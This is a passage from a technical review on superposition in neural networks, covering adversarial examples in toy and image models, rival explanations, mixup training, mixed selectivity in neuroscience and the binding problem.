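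For example, suppose the five features in the pentagon from the previous section are classes with one input value each, and the attacker wants the network to answer "fur" when the correct answer is "wheel".

| Class | Input before | Best change | Input after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Fur | 0.25 | +0.10 | 0.35 |
| Water | 0.25 | +0.17 | 0.42 |
| Text | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
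| Window | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0.08 |

At this point the scores for "wheel" and "fur" are equal, and a slightly larger change makes the network output "fur". But the input for "wheel" is still more than twice as large as any other. The largest changes are to "water" and "window", which are neither the true class nor the target.

In a network with five dimensions and no overlap, changing the inputs for "water" and "window" would not help the attacker. The attacker would have to raise the input for "fur" above the input for "wheel", which would take a change nearly twice as large (0.53 instead of 0.28) and would make "fur" the correct answer.

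### What the alignment shows

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with the attacks that PGD found, using five networks of each of three sizes and 1,000 attacks per network. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random changes of the same length, the average cosine similarity was about zero.

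They conclude that PGD exploits interference, but the alignment alone doesn't establish this. The formula holds for any linear network, whether or not the class directions overlap. PGD follows the gradient of the same scores, so its answer should roughly match the formula's even without superposition. Shi and colleagues also object that the formula alone does not identify superposition as the source of the vulnerability. The argument therefore depends on the controls, which vary the overlap.

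In the most direct control, the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. Training then placed the class directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. If the directions are also equally long, attacks must fail, because each class's score is then proportional to the sum of its own group, so any change that alters the prediction also alters the true class. The experiment also shows that training finds this arrangement when the layer is wide enough. It cannot show how a narrow layer would behave without overlap, because the class directions cannot all be at right angles when there are more classes than dimensions.

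Widening a layer also gives a network more capacity, so a second control held the width at two dimensions and varied the number of classes. In the 2025 version, robust accuracy (the share of inputs classified correctly under attack) at an attack budget of 0.1 was 100 per cent with two classes, 88 with four, 75 with six and 56 with eight. Accuracy without an attack never fell below 99.6 per cent, so the networks had not become worse classifiers in general.

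Another test kept one class at right angles to all the others during training. An attack designed to move an input from one of the overlapping classes to another then left the inputs of the separate class unchanged. This agrees with the idea that attacks work through overlap, but it is more a check on the algebra than independent evidence, because the formula already gives a change of zero for an input with no overlap.

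### Attacks that transfer between networks

An attack designed for one network often fools another trained separately, and the formula may explain why. Rotating all of a network's directions together doesn't change their overlaps, so it doesn't change the best attack either. Two networks with quite different weights should therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks if their directions have the same overlaps.

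To test this, Stevinson and colleagues varied which classes tend to occur together in the training data. With seven independent classes in two dimensions, networks that started from different random weights arranged the classes differently. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours often occurred together and distant classes rarely did, the networks converged to nearly the same arrangement.

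In the 2025 version, the similarity of the arrangements rose from 0.23 to 0.88, and the share of attacks that transferred rose from 18 to 94 per cent. When classes were correlated in pairs, the similarity was 0.47 and 32 per cent of attacks transferred. In the revised paper, transfer rose from 5 to 98 per cent. An attack fails in a network with a different arrangement because contributions that added up in the original network partly cancel.

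This is better evidence than the alignment, because it concerns which overlaps a network has and not just its linearity. But the cyclic pattern also makes neighbouring classes occur together in the inputs. More inputs will therefore fall near the boundary between the same two classes in every network, and some attacks might transfer for that reason alone.

### The 2026 replication

In August 2026, participants in a summer research fellowship repeated the toy experiments and confirmed the three main results: attacks match the formula, robustness falls as superposition increases, and attacks transfer better between networks with similar arrangements. Their PGD attacks matched the formula almost perfectly, with a cosine of 1.00 at all three sizes. They think their cosines are higher than the original ones because they let PGD continue to the best change it could find, while the original experiments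 stopped it as soon as the prediction changed.

The replicators also confirmed that alignment alone is weak evidence, because in networks without superposition, the attacks matched the formula just as closely but failed to cause errors. They found that attacks succeeded more often between pairs of classes with more interference, so superposition predicts which errors are easy to cause as well as how many there are.

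The effects differed in size. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, from the revised paper, its released code and the replication.

| Dimensions | Source | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Paper | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 2 | Released code | 98.6 | 80.1 | 34.3 | 11.4 |
| 2 | Replication | 100 | 79.5 | 50.4 | 18.7 |
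| 5 | Paper | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |
| 5 | Released code | 95.0 | 97.0 | 66.4 | 36.7 |
| 5 | Replication | 97.3 | 70.5 | 50.6 | 30.1 |

The replicators attribute their higher values in two dimensions to longer training (20,000 steps instead of 5,000). In five dimensions, most of their values are lower because they used a stronger attack, which the paper describes but the released code lacks. This attack restarts five times from random positions and takes larger steps. With the weaker attack in the released code, robustness in five dimensions rises slightly, from 95 to 97 per cent, before it falls, so a weak attack can hide some of the effect of superposition.

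The figures for one class per dimension seem to contradict the result that no attack succeeded without compression. If none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, robust accuracy should be 100 per cent, not 98.7 or 92.0. The paper does not reconcile these figures, but two explanations are plausible.

One possible explanation is that the two measures count different attacks. The zero refers to attacks that change the prediction without changing the true class. If robust accuracy compares the new prediction with the original class, it also counts attacks that change the true class by making another group the largest. This is easy to do when two groups are nearly tied.

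The other explanation is incomplete training. If the directions are not quite at right angles or not quite equally long, the network can misjudge near-ties. The replication used four times as many training steps and reached 100 per cent in two dimensions, which fits this explanation. However, its 97.3 per cent in five dimensions suggests that longer training does not fully solve the problem.

According to Stevinson and colleagues, training arranges features that occur together so that they interfere with each other as little as possible. The replicators also varied how reliably the features in a pair occur together. In layers with spare capacity, the two directions stayed close to right angles or further apart. In the narrowest layers, they moved towards each other as the features occurred together more reliably, until each pair had merged into a single direction. This is an extreme form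 of the side-by-side arrangement that Elhage and colleagues saw.

Merging two features causes little error in training, where the presence of one nearly always implies the other. On an unfamiliar input that contains only one of them, the readouts of both would be high. If "wheel" and "road" had merged, a wheel leaning against a sofa would also activate "road". A combination that was rare in training is enough to cause this error, even without an attacker.

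### Image classifiers

Most features of a trained image classifier are unknown, but its class directions are easy to find because they are the weights of the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues used these directions to repeat their test on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of small patches. They trained it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, froze its weights, and inserted a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the class scores. With fewer than ten dimensions, the class directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

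Shi and colleagues report in the revised paper that the structure of the attacks correlates more strongly with the interference among the classes as the bottleneck narrows. One would expect this if the attacks use the overlaps.

The bottleneck makes the network much less accurate. In the 2025 version, accuracy on unaltered images was 81 per cent with ten dimensions, 76 with five, 67 with three and 54 with two. The interference account therefore fits best in networks that classify too poorly to be of much use.

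Tightening the bottleneck also had little effect on overall vulnerability. Shi and colleagues describe accuracy under attack in the revised paper as low and roughly the same at every width, even though attacks on networks with wide bottlenecks have less to do with the overlaps among the classes. So in these classifiers, interference in the last layer seems to affect what a successful attack looks like, but it is probably not the main reason attacks succeed. The main reason may be interference among unknown features in earlier layers, or something else entirely.

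The 2025 version reported more favourable results. It divided robust accuracy by accuracy on unaltered images, to allow for the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. At an L2 budget of 0.5, this ratio rose from 58.5 per cent with two dimensions to 72.6 per cent with ten. But the division may not remove the bottleneck's effect, because a classifier that is right only 54 per cent of the time probably also has smaller margins on its correct answers, which would make them easier to change for reasons unrelated to overlap. A similar experiment with ResNet-18, which was 92 per cent accurate before compression, showed the same trends.

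One comparison does support a role for compression. Images that fooled a bottlenecked network also shifted the class scores of the original network, which had no bottleneck, in a similar way, but not far enough to change its answers. The attack was therefore not just an artefact of the added layer, but it took the compression to turn the shifted scores into wrong answers.

Resemblance between classes complicates this. Across random initializations, the networks consistently placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together in the bottleneck. An attack that turns a cat into a dog may therefore exploit a real similarity between the animals, which the overlap reflects.

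The paper also reports results for a vision transformer that was pretrained on millions of other photographs and classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. The classes were evenly spaced in its bottleneck, and their order varied between random starts. This suggests that the stable arrangement in the weaker networks reflected the classes they already tended to confuse.

### Rival explanations

Researchers have also proposed causes of adversarial examples that don't require shared directions. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed them to networks behaving largely linearly in high-dimensional spaces. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of these values, with each weight either 0.1 or −0.1. Raising every value with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other value by 0.01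 increases the score by about 3, while changes of the same size in random directions typically shift it by less than 0.06. These small effects add up whether or not any features share directions.

In the argmax task, the true class depends only on sums of input values, so a linear network can match it exactly and have no adversarial examples, as the uncompressed network does. This doesn't necessarily count against the linearity account for images, because nobody can write the true class of a photograph as a weighted sum of its pixels. The linearity and superposition accounts are also compatible, since linearity explains how small changes add up to a large one, and superposition gives a reason why a class score would respond to inputs unrelated to the class.

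Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of patterns in the data. On their account, these "non-robust features" help to predict an image's class, but people don't notice them and small changes to the image can alter them. Networks use them because training rewards correct predictions.

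The best evidence from Ilyas et al. is a training experiment. They altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. The new network still learned to classify unaltered images correctly, which would be hard to explain if the alterations were meaningless noise. Gorton and Lewis reply that interference could produce the same result, because an attack that works through overlapping features activates combinations of features that the network uses. They don't test this interpretation.

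The argmax task has no non-robust features in this sense, because every number in a group counts equally towards the true class. Overlap alone creates adversarial examples in this task, so non-robust features are not required for them. This result does not show whether overlap or non-robust features matter more in photographs, where both may be present.

### Sufficient or necessary?

The controls on the argmax task support the claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, because adding overlap to a network that otherwise has no adversarial examples creates them. Superposition is not necessary, however, since the 2025 paper presents a network that has adversarial examples without it.

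This network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The input for each number is a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the number's place and zeros elsewhere. The network learns to represent each number by its sines and cosines at about seven frequencies, and combines these to get the answer. Stevinson and colleagues treat the sines and cosines as the features. These features have directions at right angles to each other, and the network gets every test sum right.

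The network is nonetheless brittle. For the sum 0 + 0, a change of length 0.17 to the first list was enough to produce a wrong answer. A change built from waves at the network's own frequencies, without gradient search, had to be of length 0.22, and a change to a single entry had to be of length 0.97. None of the attacks worked on networks that had learned other frequencies. The small added entries mix the sines and cosines of many other numbers into those of the correct one, so later layers calculate with wrong values.

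Whether this network lacks superposition depends on which features one chooses. One could treat "the number is 5" as a feature, and likewise for the other 112 numbers. That gives 113 features in about 14 dimensions (a sine and a cosine at each of seven frequencies), so their directions must overlap. Exactly one feature is active at a time, so a decoder can still identify it. With these features, the network meets both conditions of the definition that Shi and colleagues use, and the attack slightly activates many overlapping features, as in the toy model. This makes the counterexample less clear. According to Shi and colleagues, the revised paper leaves open whether superposition is necessary.

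### From crafted inputs to unfamiliar ones

Even proof that superposition causes every adversarial example would be little evidence of how often a network fails on ordinary unfamiliar inputs, because an attack finds the worst change within a size limit, however rare that change is. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, typically only about 1/55 of a random change's length lies along the best direction for an attacker. If the network's scores are roughly linear, a random change would have to be about 55 times as long as the attacker's to affect them as much.

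Stevinson and colleagues compared the effects of adversarial attacks and random noise on a vision transformer, using ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly when unaltered. Attacks that changed no input value by more than 0.02 reduced its accuracy to zero, while its accuracy with random noise was 98 per cent.

Unfamiliar inputs differ from both random noise and adversarial examples. A photograph of a cat at a window differs from a photograph of a wheel in almost every pixel, by far more than an attack is allowed to change, and the differences follow the structure of real objects. Unfamiliar inputs might therefore activate overlapping features together more or less often than expected by chance. An attack also starts from an input whose true class is known, while a picture of a microscope may not belong to any of the listed classes.

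In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the test closest to ordinary unfamiliar inputs used corrupted images. Shi and colleagues report that as the bottleneck changed, robustness to these corruptions followed accuracy on unaltered images, while robustness to attacks stayed low. A narrower bottleneck made the network worse at recognising both corrupted and clean images, so the results on corrupted images give no separate evidence of interference.

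## How does a mixture of feature directions differ from a mixture of stimuli?

An image made by laying a photograph of a cat over a photograph of a bus contains both, so a network that detects both is correct. An adversarial example contains one thing, but the network classifies it as another. People use the word "mixing" for both situations and for a third that is harmless.

In a stimulus mixture, the components are already combined in the input, as when a paragraph switches between French and English. A correct output identifies every component. The typical error is to identify the stronger component and miss the weaker one.

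Several features can also be active at the same time. This mixing happens inside a layer on nearly every input, because even a plain photograph of a cat has fur, whiskers and pointed ears. A correct readout of the layer includes all of these features. Adding their directions causes no error as long as the directions are at right angles to each other.

Overlap between feature directions is a property of the network and doesn't depend on the input. The correct output is still the list of features the input has, but overlap makes one feature's activity affect another's readout. This can produce a false activation or hide a feature that is present.

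Overlapping feature directions, simultaneously active features and mixed stimuli often occur together. Overlap has no effect until some feature is active, and a mixture of two stimuli usually activates more features than either stimulus alone. To see which of the three causes an error, we have to vary them separately.

### One stimulus or two, with and without overlap

A single photograph of the cat at the window from the pentagon example has fur and a window, each at strength 1. We can compare it with an overlay, made by averaging a photograph of a cat against a plain wall and one of an empty window pixel by pixel. We assume for now that the layer responds linearly, so the overlay has fur and a window at strength 0.5 each.

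Both inputs go to the same two layers. One has five dimensions, with the five feature directions at right angles to each other. The other has two dimensions, with the five directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

| Input | Right angles | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph of a cat at a window | fur 1, window 1, wheel 0 | fur 0.19, window 0.19, wheel 0.62 |
| A cat and a window, overlaid at half strength | fur 0.5, window 0.5, wheel 0 | fur 0.10, window 0.10, wheel 0.31 |

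At the earlier threshold of 0.35, the layer without overlap detects fur and a window in both inputs. The overlay's readouts for these two features are weak but correct, and its wheel readout is exactly zero. The pentagon layer falsely detects a wheel in the single photograph, which isn't a mixture of stimuli. So a blended input is neither necessary nor sufficient for a false activation.

When the pentagon layer receives the overlay, all the readouts fall below the threshold, so it detects no feature. The vector is shorter but still points along "wheel". A classifier that has to choose, again using ten times the readouts as scores, gives "wheel" 80 per cent. In the layer without overlap, the same rule gives "fur" and "window" 49.5 per cent each. A cutoff of 60 per cent would therefore reject the correct pair from that layer and accept "wheel" from the pentagon layer.

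The omission error occurs with unequal overlays. If an overlay is 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent window, the layer without overlap has readouts of 0.7 for the cat and 0.3 for the window, and the window is omitted because its readout is below the threshold.

In a wide layer, averaging two photographs can even reduce interference. Take the earlier random estimate, with 5,000 features in 512 dimensions, and two photographs with ten different features each. The overlay has twenty active features at strength 0.5, which gives the interference a standard deviation of

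$$\sqrt{\frac{20 \times 0.5^2}{512}} = 0.10,$$

compared with 0.14 for one of the photographs alone. At a threshold of 0.5, there are almost no false activations, but the layer misses about half of the features that are present. Many networks, however, rescale their activation vectors to a standard length. If this one did, the true features would return to a strength of about 0.71 and the interference to 0.14. The layer would then miss about one of the twenty features and report about one that is absent.

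### Blending two images need not blend their activations

All of this assumed that averaging two images averages their activations. A nonlinear layer doesn't guarantee that. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, in general

$$h\!\left(\frac{x+x'}{2}\right) \neq \frac{h(x)+h(x')}{2}.$$

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which the input is −1, 0 or 1 and the correct output is its square. The average of −1 and 1 is 0, and the correct output for 0 is 0. But the correct output for both −1 and 1 is 1, so the average of their outputs is 1.

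A ReLU has a similar effect. Suppose a neuron responds to the brightness of a patch, with a bias of −0.6. If the patch is white (brightness 1) in one photograph and black (0) in the other, the neuron's activations are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2. In the overlay, the patch is grey (0.5), and the neuron's activation is 0.

In the first layer, a neuron's response to the average of two images is never greater than the average of its responses to each image, because a weighted sum followed by a ReLU is a convex function. A neuron that outputs zero for both images therefore also outputs zero for their average.

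Later layers have no such limit, because they can combine earlier neurons with negative weights. For a patch of brightness $x$, two layers can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x)\bigr).$$

The neuron's activation is zero for black, zero for white and 0.5 for mid-grey. The overlay activates the neuron although neither photograph does, and this activation is correct because the overlay has a grey patch. Similarly, the outlines of two objects can cross in the overlay to form a shape that neither photograph contains.

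A network that mistakes an overlay of two photographs for some third thing may have made either of two errors. The directions of features from the two photographs may have added up to the direction of a feature absent from the overlay, or the network may have correctly detected a pattern that the overlay created and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### Training on mixtures

Some training methods use blends on purpose. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained networks on random pairs of examples, averaging both the inputs and the labels:

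$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Here $y_i$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda = 0.7$ for a cat and a dog, the network receives a blend of 70 per cent cat photograph and 30 per cent dog photograph, and is trained to give the two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

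Blending training examples is meant to make the network's output change linearly between them. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reduces erratic predictions outside the training data. Blending also lowered the error rate on ordinary photographs. With one version of ResNet-18, it fell from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 25.6 to 21.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Blending only examples of the same class did not produce these gains.

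On ImageNet, mixup worked best when one photograph usually dominated the blend, and stronger blending left the networks underfitted. The gain also seems to depend on a network's spare capacity. On a collection of spoken commands, mixup raised the test error of a small network from 10.3 to as much as 11.3 per cent, but lowered that of a larger one from 4.6 to as little as 3.4 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested networks on blends of random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images, counting a "miss" whenever the network predicted neither image's class. A network trained with mixup had fewer misses than one with ordinary training. So an ordinary classifier sometimes assigns a blend of two images to a third class.

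We would expect a miss if two class directions added up to a third, but a miss alone doesn't show that this was the cause. As with the house numbers, crowding among the ten class directions is unlikely, though features in earlier layers could interfere. The overlay could also look like something else, as when a ship over a patch of green starts to resemble a frog. The classifier also has no way to answer "neither".

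Mixup training also changes what the output means. Before it, an output of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog indicates uncertainty about which animal is in the picture, but afterwards it can also mean that the picture contains both.

The blended label isn't always right either. In the example with squares, mixup blends the inputs −1 and 1 into 0 and sets a target of 1, although 0 squared is 0. Over all pairs, with $\lambda$ equally likely to take any value, the targets exceed the true squares by 2/9 on average. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* uses this to prove that a model with no errors on the original data does not minimise the mixup loss, so training on blends would make that model worse.

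Manifold mixup (Verma et al., 2019) moves the blending inside the network. For each batch of training examples, it picks a layer at random and averages the activation vectors of two inputs at that layer. The remaining layers learn to produce the blended label. The blended activation vector is an average by construction, so the nonlinear layers before that point no longer matter for the comparison.

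Suppose that a two-dimensional layer has one activation vector for each of four classes, at the corners of a square. An equal blend of either pair of opposite corners lands in the centre. The two blends need different labels but have the same vector, so some error is unavoidable. In three dimensions, the four vectors can form a tetrahedron, which gives every blend its own position. More generally, a linear readout with a bias can give every blend of $k$ classes its exact label only if the layer has at least $k-1$ dimensions.

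So training on blended activations penalises an arrangement like the pentagon when the overlapping directions represent labelled classes. The network's many unlabelled features affect the loss only indirectly. Two of them can still overlap with a third if their blend rarely changes the class.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists also talk about mixing when one neuron responds to several things. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied this in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They looked at the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps with following rules and planning. Neurons there respond to combinations of task variables, such as which picture an animal has just seen and what it must do with that picture.

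A neuron that responds to a combination of variables can help a downstream neuron make a decision. Let $a$ be 1 for one picture and 0 for another, and let $b$ be 1 for one rule and 0 for another. Suppose an animal should respond only if exactly one of them is 1. With one neuron for $a$ and one for $b$, the four situations form the corners of a square. The two that require a response are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. If we add a neuron that responds only when both are 1, with activity $ab$, the weighted sum $a + b - 2ab$ is 1 exactly when the animal should respond, so a single downstream neuron can make the decision.

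This works only if the mixing is nonlinear. A neuron with activity $a + b$ also responds to both variables, but it adds nothing to what the first two neurons already provide.

Rigotti and colleagues measured the dimension of the population's activity, which is the number of independent directions in which it varies across task situations. According to Shi and colleagues, after resampling enlarged the population, the recorded activity reached the highest dimension the estimate allowed. A simulated population with the same amount of noise, in which each neuron responded to only one variable, stayed below that maximum.

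It is less certain how common such neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear mixed selectivity in part of the prefrontal cortex, and even less in a region further back.

Mixed selectivity concerns how many dimensions the activity fills, while superposition concerns how many features share the available dimensions. In the example, three neurons represent two variables, so the variables don't have to share dimensions. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) write superposition as $y = Az$, where $z$ lists the features and $y$ the smaller number of neural responses, and note that it typically gives rise to mixed selectivity. But mixed selectivity doesn't imply superposition, just as polysemantic neurons don't.

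### When mixed responses hide the separate stimuli

Orhan and Ma (2015) studied stimulus mixing, in which a neuron's response to two stimuli shown together is a kind of average of its responses to each. They asked how accurately one can recover each stimulus from the population's noisy activity. As Shi and colleagues report, mixing made recovery worse whenever the averaging weights were positive and symmetric, at least for large populations with additive noise. In numerical comparisons, mixing reduced accuracy more than either halving the strength of the neurons' responses or doubling the noise variance relative to the mean response.

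A simplified version with two neurons shows how this happens. Let two stimuli have values $s_1$ and $s_2$, and let the neurons respond with

$$r_1 = w s_1 + (1-w)s_2, \qquad r_2 = (1-w)s_1 + w s_2,$$

plus independent noise of variance 1. Solving for $s_1$ gives an estimate whose noise variance is $\bigl(w^2+(1-w)^2\bigr)/(2w-1)^2$. The sum of the stimuli is easier to estimate, since $r_1 + r_2 = s_1 + s_2$ for any $w$.

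| Weight $w$ | Overlap of the two stimuli's directions | Noise variance of the estimate of $s_1$ | Noise variance of the estimate of $s_1+s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 13 | 2 |

At $w = 0.5$ the two neurons respond identically, so nothing can separate the stimuli. Mixing therefore harms a task that needs each stimulus, but not one that needs only their sum. Orhan and Ma similarly suggest in their discussion that mixing may suit tasks that depend on a function of the stimuli.

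The overlap in the second column works much like interference between features, but stimulus mixing differs from superposition in three ways. First, two neurons represent two stimuli here, so without noise the stimuli can be recovered exactly for every $w$ except 0.5, whereas the pentagon layer makes its error even without noise. Second, both stimuli have a value on every trial, so there is no sparsity to exploit. Third, Orhan and Ma considered estimators that are linear or correct on average, which excludes the biased ReLU that a network uses to remove small interference.

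This example would even meet both conditions, overlap and recovery, that Shi and colleagues use to define superposition. For that reason, they also count the recoverable features per dimension. A layer holds more features than it has dimensions only if this count is above one, and here it is exactly one.

*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* finds that nonlinear mixing makes stimuli easier to tell apart. This need not contradict Orhan and Ma, who used a different measure and studied averaging, which pushes responses together. The paper measures the smallest distance between the responses to any two stimuli, because noise confuses the closest pairs first. Suppose that one population has a neuron for each value of $a$ and of $b$, and another uses nonlinear mixing, with a neuron for each of their four combinations. Both need four neurons. If the total squared activity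 is the same, the smallest distance is 1.4 in the first and 2 in the second.

Experiments with overlapping stimuli show that a blended response can still contain both components. *Neural coding of multiple motion speeds in visual cortical area MT* studied responses in a motion-sensitive brain area to two overlapping patterns moving at different speeds. A decoder could extract both speeds from the population's activity, sometimes even when that activity had only one peak. When one speed was four times the other, the decoder separated them at low and intermediate speeds but was uncertain for 20 and 80 degrees per second. When one speed was only twice the other, the decoder barely separated them except at very low speeds. Two stimuli were present in every case, so the difference was in how similar the population's responses to them were.

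The brain may also partly avoid blending stimuli by representing them at different times. *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex* reports that neurons in the first visual area of macaque monkeys can fluctuate between representing one stimulus and the other, but only when the two stimuli form separate objects. A network that processes an image in a single pass cannot alternate, so it has to represent everything in one activation vector per layer. When a scene contains several objects, this also raises the problem of which property belongs to which object.

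### Telling the cases apart

The simplest way to find out what a network's readouts depend on is to cover one component of the picture and see which readouts fall. In the pentagon layer, covering either the window or the cat lowers the wheel's readout from 0.62 to 0.31, which is below the threshold for detecting a wheel, although neither covered region looks like a wheel. If the picture also contained a real wheel at strength 1, the wheel's readout would stay above 1 after covering either of the other two.

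Some readouts rise when part of the input is removed, which is another sign of overlap. Covering the window raises the readout for fur from 0.19 to 1, because the window's direction no longer cancels part of it. In an extreme case from Shi and colleagues, three equally strong features in the triangle arrangement cancel completely. Removing one raises the readout for each of the others from zero to half its true strength.

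This test can miss interference that comes from many features. In the random estimate with 512 dimensions and twenty active features, removing one feature typically changes an absent feature's readout by only 0.04, so the false readout may persist whichever one is removed. Detecting this interference would require removing features in groups.

The test can also give a false positive. A network may have a legitimate feature for "cat at a window", which should disappear when either the cat or the window does. A shortcut, such as using snow to recognize huskies, produces a similar dependence without any overlap between feature directions. A photograph with a grey rectangle over the window is also an unfamiliar input, and the rectangle's edges may activate other features.

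A second test compares the activation vector of a blend with the average of the vectors for its components. If they match, the layer has only added the components, and any readout for a third feature was already present in weaker form. In the pentagon layer, the readout for "wheel" is 0.31 each for the cat alone and the window alone, which adds up to the 0.62 for the single photograph. If the vectors don't match, nonlinear processing has added or removed something. For example, the grey-patch neuron's activation is zero for each photograph but 0.5 for their overlay.

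A match doesn't show that the directions overlap, though. In the two-by-two comparison, the overlay's vector equals the average in both layers, yet only one layer favours the wheel. Testing for overlap also requires checking the third feature's readout, which requires knowing that feature's direction. Manifold mixup complicates the test too, because it trains a network's later layers to respond more linearly to blends. If a layer rescales its activations, the two vectors' directions can be compared but their lengths can't.

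Checking whether the blend's activation vector resembles those of real wheels can mislead. Liu and colleagues explain that the dot product of two activation vectors, $y \cdot y' = z^{\top}A^{\top}A\,z'$, depends on the overlaps in $A^{\top}A$ as well as on the features in $z$ and $z'$. In the pentagon layer, for example, the cat at the window and the lone wheel look alike by this measure but have no feature in common.

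The remaining test is to look for something wheel-like in the photograph, either by giving the network one patch at a time or by asking people what they see. If a round clock on the wall gives a high wheel readout by itself, the error probably comes from the clock's resemblance to a wheel. The readout comes from a combination if the whole picture produces it but no single patch does.

Patches miss properties that are spread over the whole input, such as evening light or the language of a text. They can also split a real wheel into pieces too small to recognise. People may overlook patterns that a network legitimately uses, such as the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues proposed. They may also see evidence that isn't there. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looked at the inputs that most strongly activate a given direction in a language model. They found a coherent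 theme for random directions about as often as for the model's neurons.

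## Why can two objects shown together be taken for a third?

Suppose a picture shows a red circle and a green square, and a network labels it as containing a red square. The picture contains something red and a square, but they are different objects. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of working out which properties belong to the same object. A network can fail at this task even if none of its feature directions overlap.

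### Two scenes with one code

Give a layer four dimensions and put each of four features on its own axis: red (1, 0, 0, 0), green (0, 1, 0, 0), circle (0, 0, 1, 0) and square (0, 0, 0, 1). If the layer stores only the sum of the features that are present, then

$$\underbrace{(\text{red}+\text{circle})+(\text{green}+\text{square})}_{\text{red circle, green square}} = (1,1,1,1) = \underbrace{(\text{green}+\text{circle})+(\text{red}+\text{square})}_{\text{green circle, red square}}.$$

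All four readouts are exactly 1 for both scenes. The directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere, and adding dimensions would change nothing. But the brackets, which show what belongs together, don't affect the sum, so later layers receive the same vector for both scenes. If a later layer detects red squares by adding the readouts for "red" and "square", it gets 2 for this picture, just as it would for a red square alone.

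The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of objects. If a scene has $n$ objects, all with different colours and different shapes, $n!$ pairings of colours with shapes have the same sum. That makes two pairings for two objects, six for three and 120 for five.

A network can still predict the pairing if some combinations are more common than others. After training on ordinary photographs, it could assign yellow to the banana and blue to the mug, and it would usually be right. It would give the same answer for a blue banana next to a yellow mug.

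People sometimes make such errors too. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) summarises the psychologist Anne Treisman's theory that attention selects one location at a time and joins the features it finds there. Without that step, people can see a red circle and a blue square as a blue circle and a red square, which is called an illusory conjunction. Models that process all parts of an image in parallel have no such explicit step, so they may make the same error.

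### The superposition catastrophe

Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, call this loss of grouping the "superposition catastrophe", citing a 1986 paper by Christoph von der Malsburg. In their example, a network has to represent that a goes with b and that b goes with c. It activates a, b and c, but it would activate the same three if a went with c and b stood alone. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, traces the idea back further, to an example Frank Rosenblatt gave in 1961. Rosenblatt's network has one unit each for "triangle", "square", "top" and "bottom". When all four are active, nothing shows which shape is at the top.

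"Superposition" in this name means adding patterns that are active at the same time. It doesn't imply that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

If whole items have overlapping patterns, different pairs of items can produce the same sum, so the network can't distinguish which pair is present. Suppose four words have the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The first two add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the last two. Giving each word its own unit avoids this problem. In an example from the University of Bristol, a network with separate units for RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY can activate all three without ambiguity.

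Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, asked whether training would produce such units when a network has to hold several words at once. According to Martin, the network received a list of one, three, five or seven words, one at a time, and then had to activate the output units for all of them together, in no particular order. It had 200 hidden units with recurrent connections, which carry activity over from one word to the next. Each three-letter word used an artificial alphabet of ten first letters, ten vowels and ten last letters.

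The experimenters counted a hidden unit as selective for a letter if its weakest response to any word containing the letter exceeded its strongest response to any word without it by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also counted units that showed the opposite pattern, responding less to words with the letter than to all other words.

With a vocabulary of 30 words, many units became selective for single words, and longer lists produced more of them. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a selective unit. With 300 words, the networks had too few hidden units for this and developed units selective for letters instead. Networks trained on single words had no letter-selective units, those trained on lists of three had about six, and those trained on lists of five or seven had 28. The experimenters concluded that networks develop selective units because they have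 to keep several things active at once, and that this might help explain why some neurons in the cortex are so selective.

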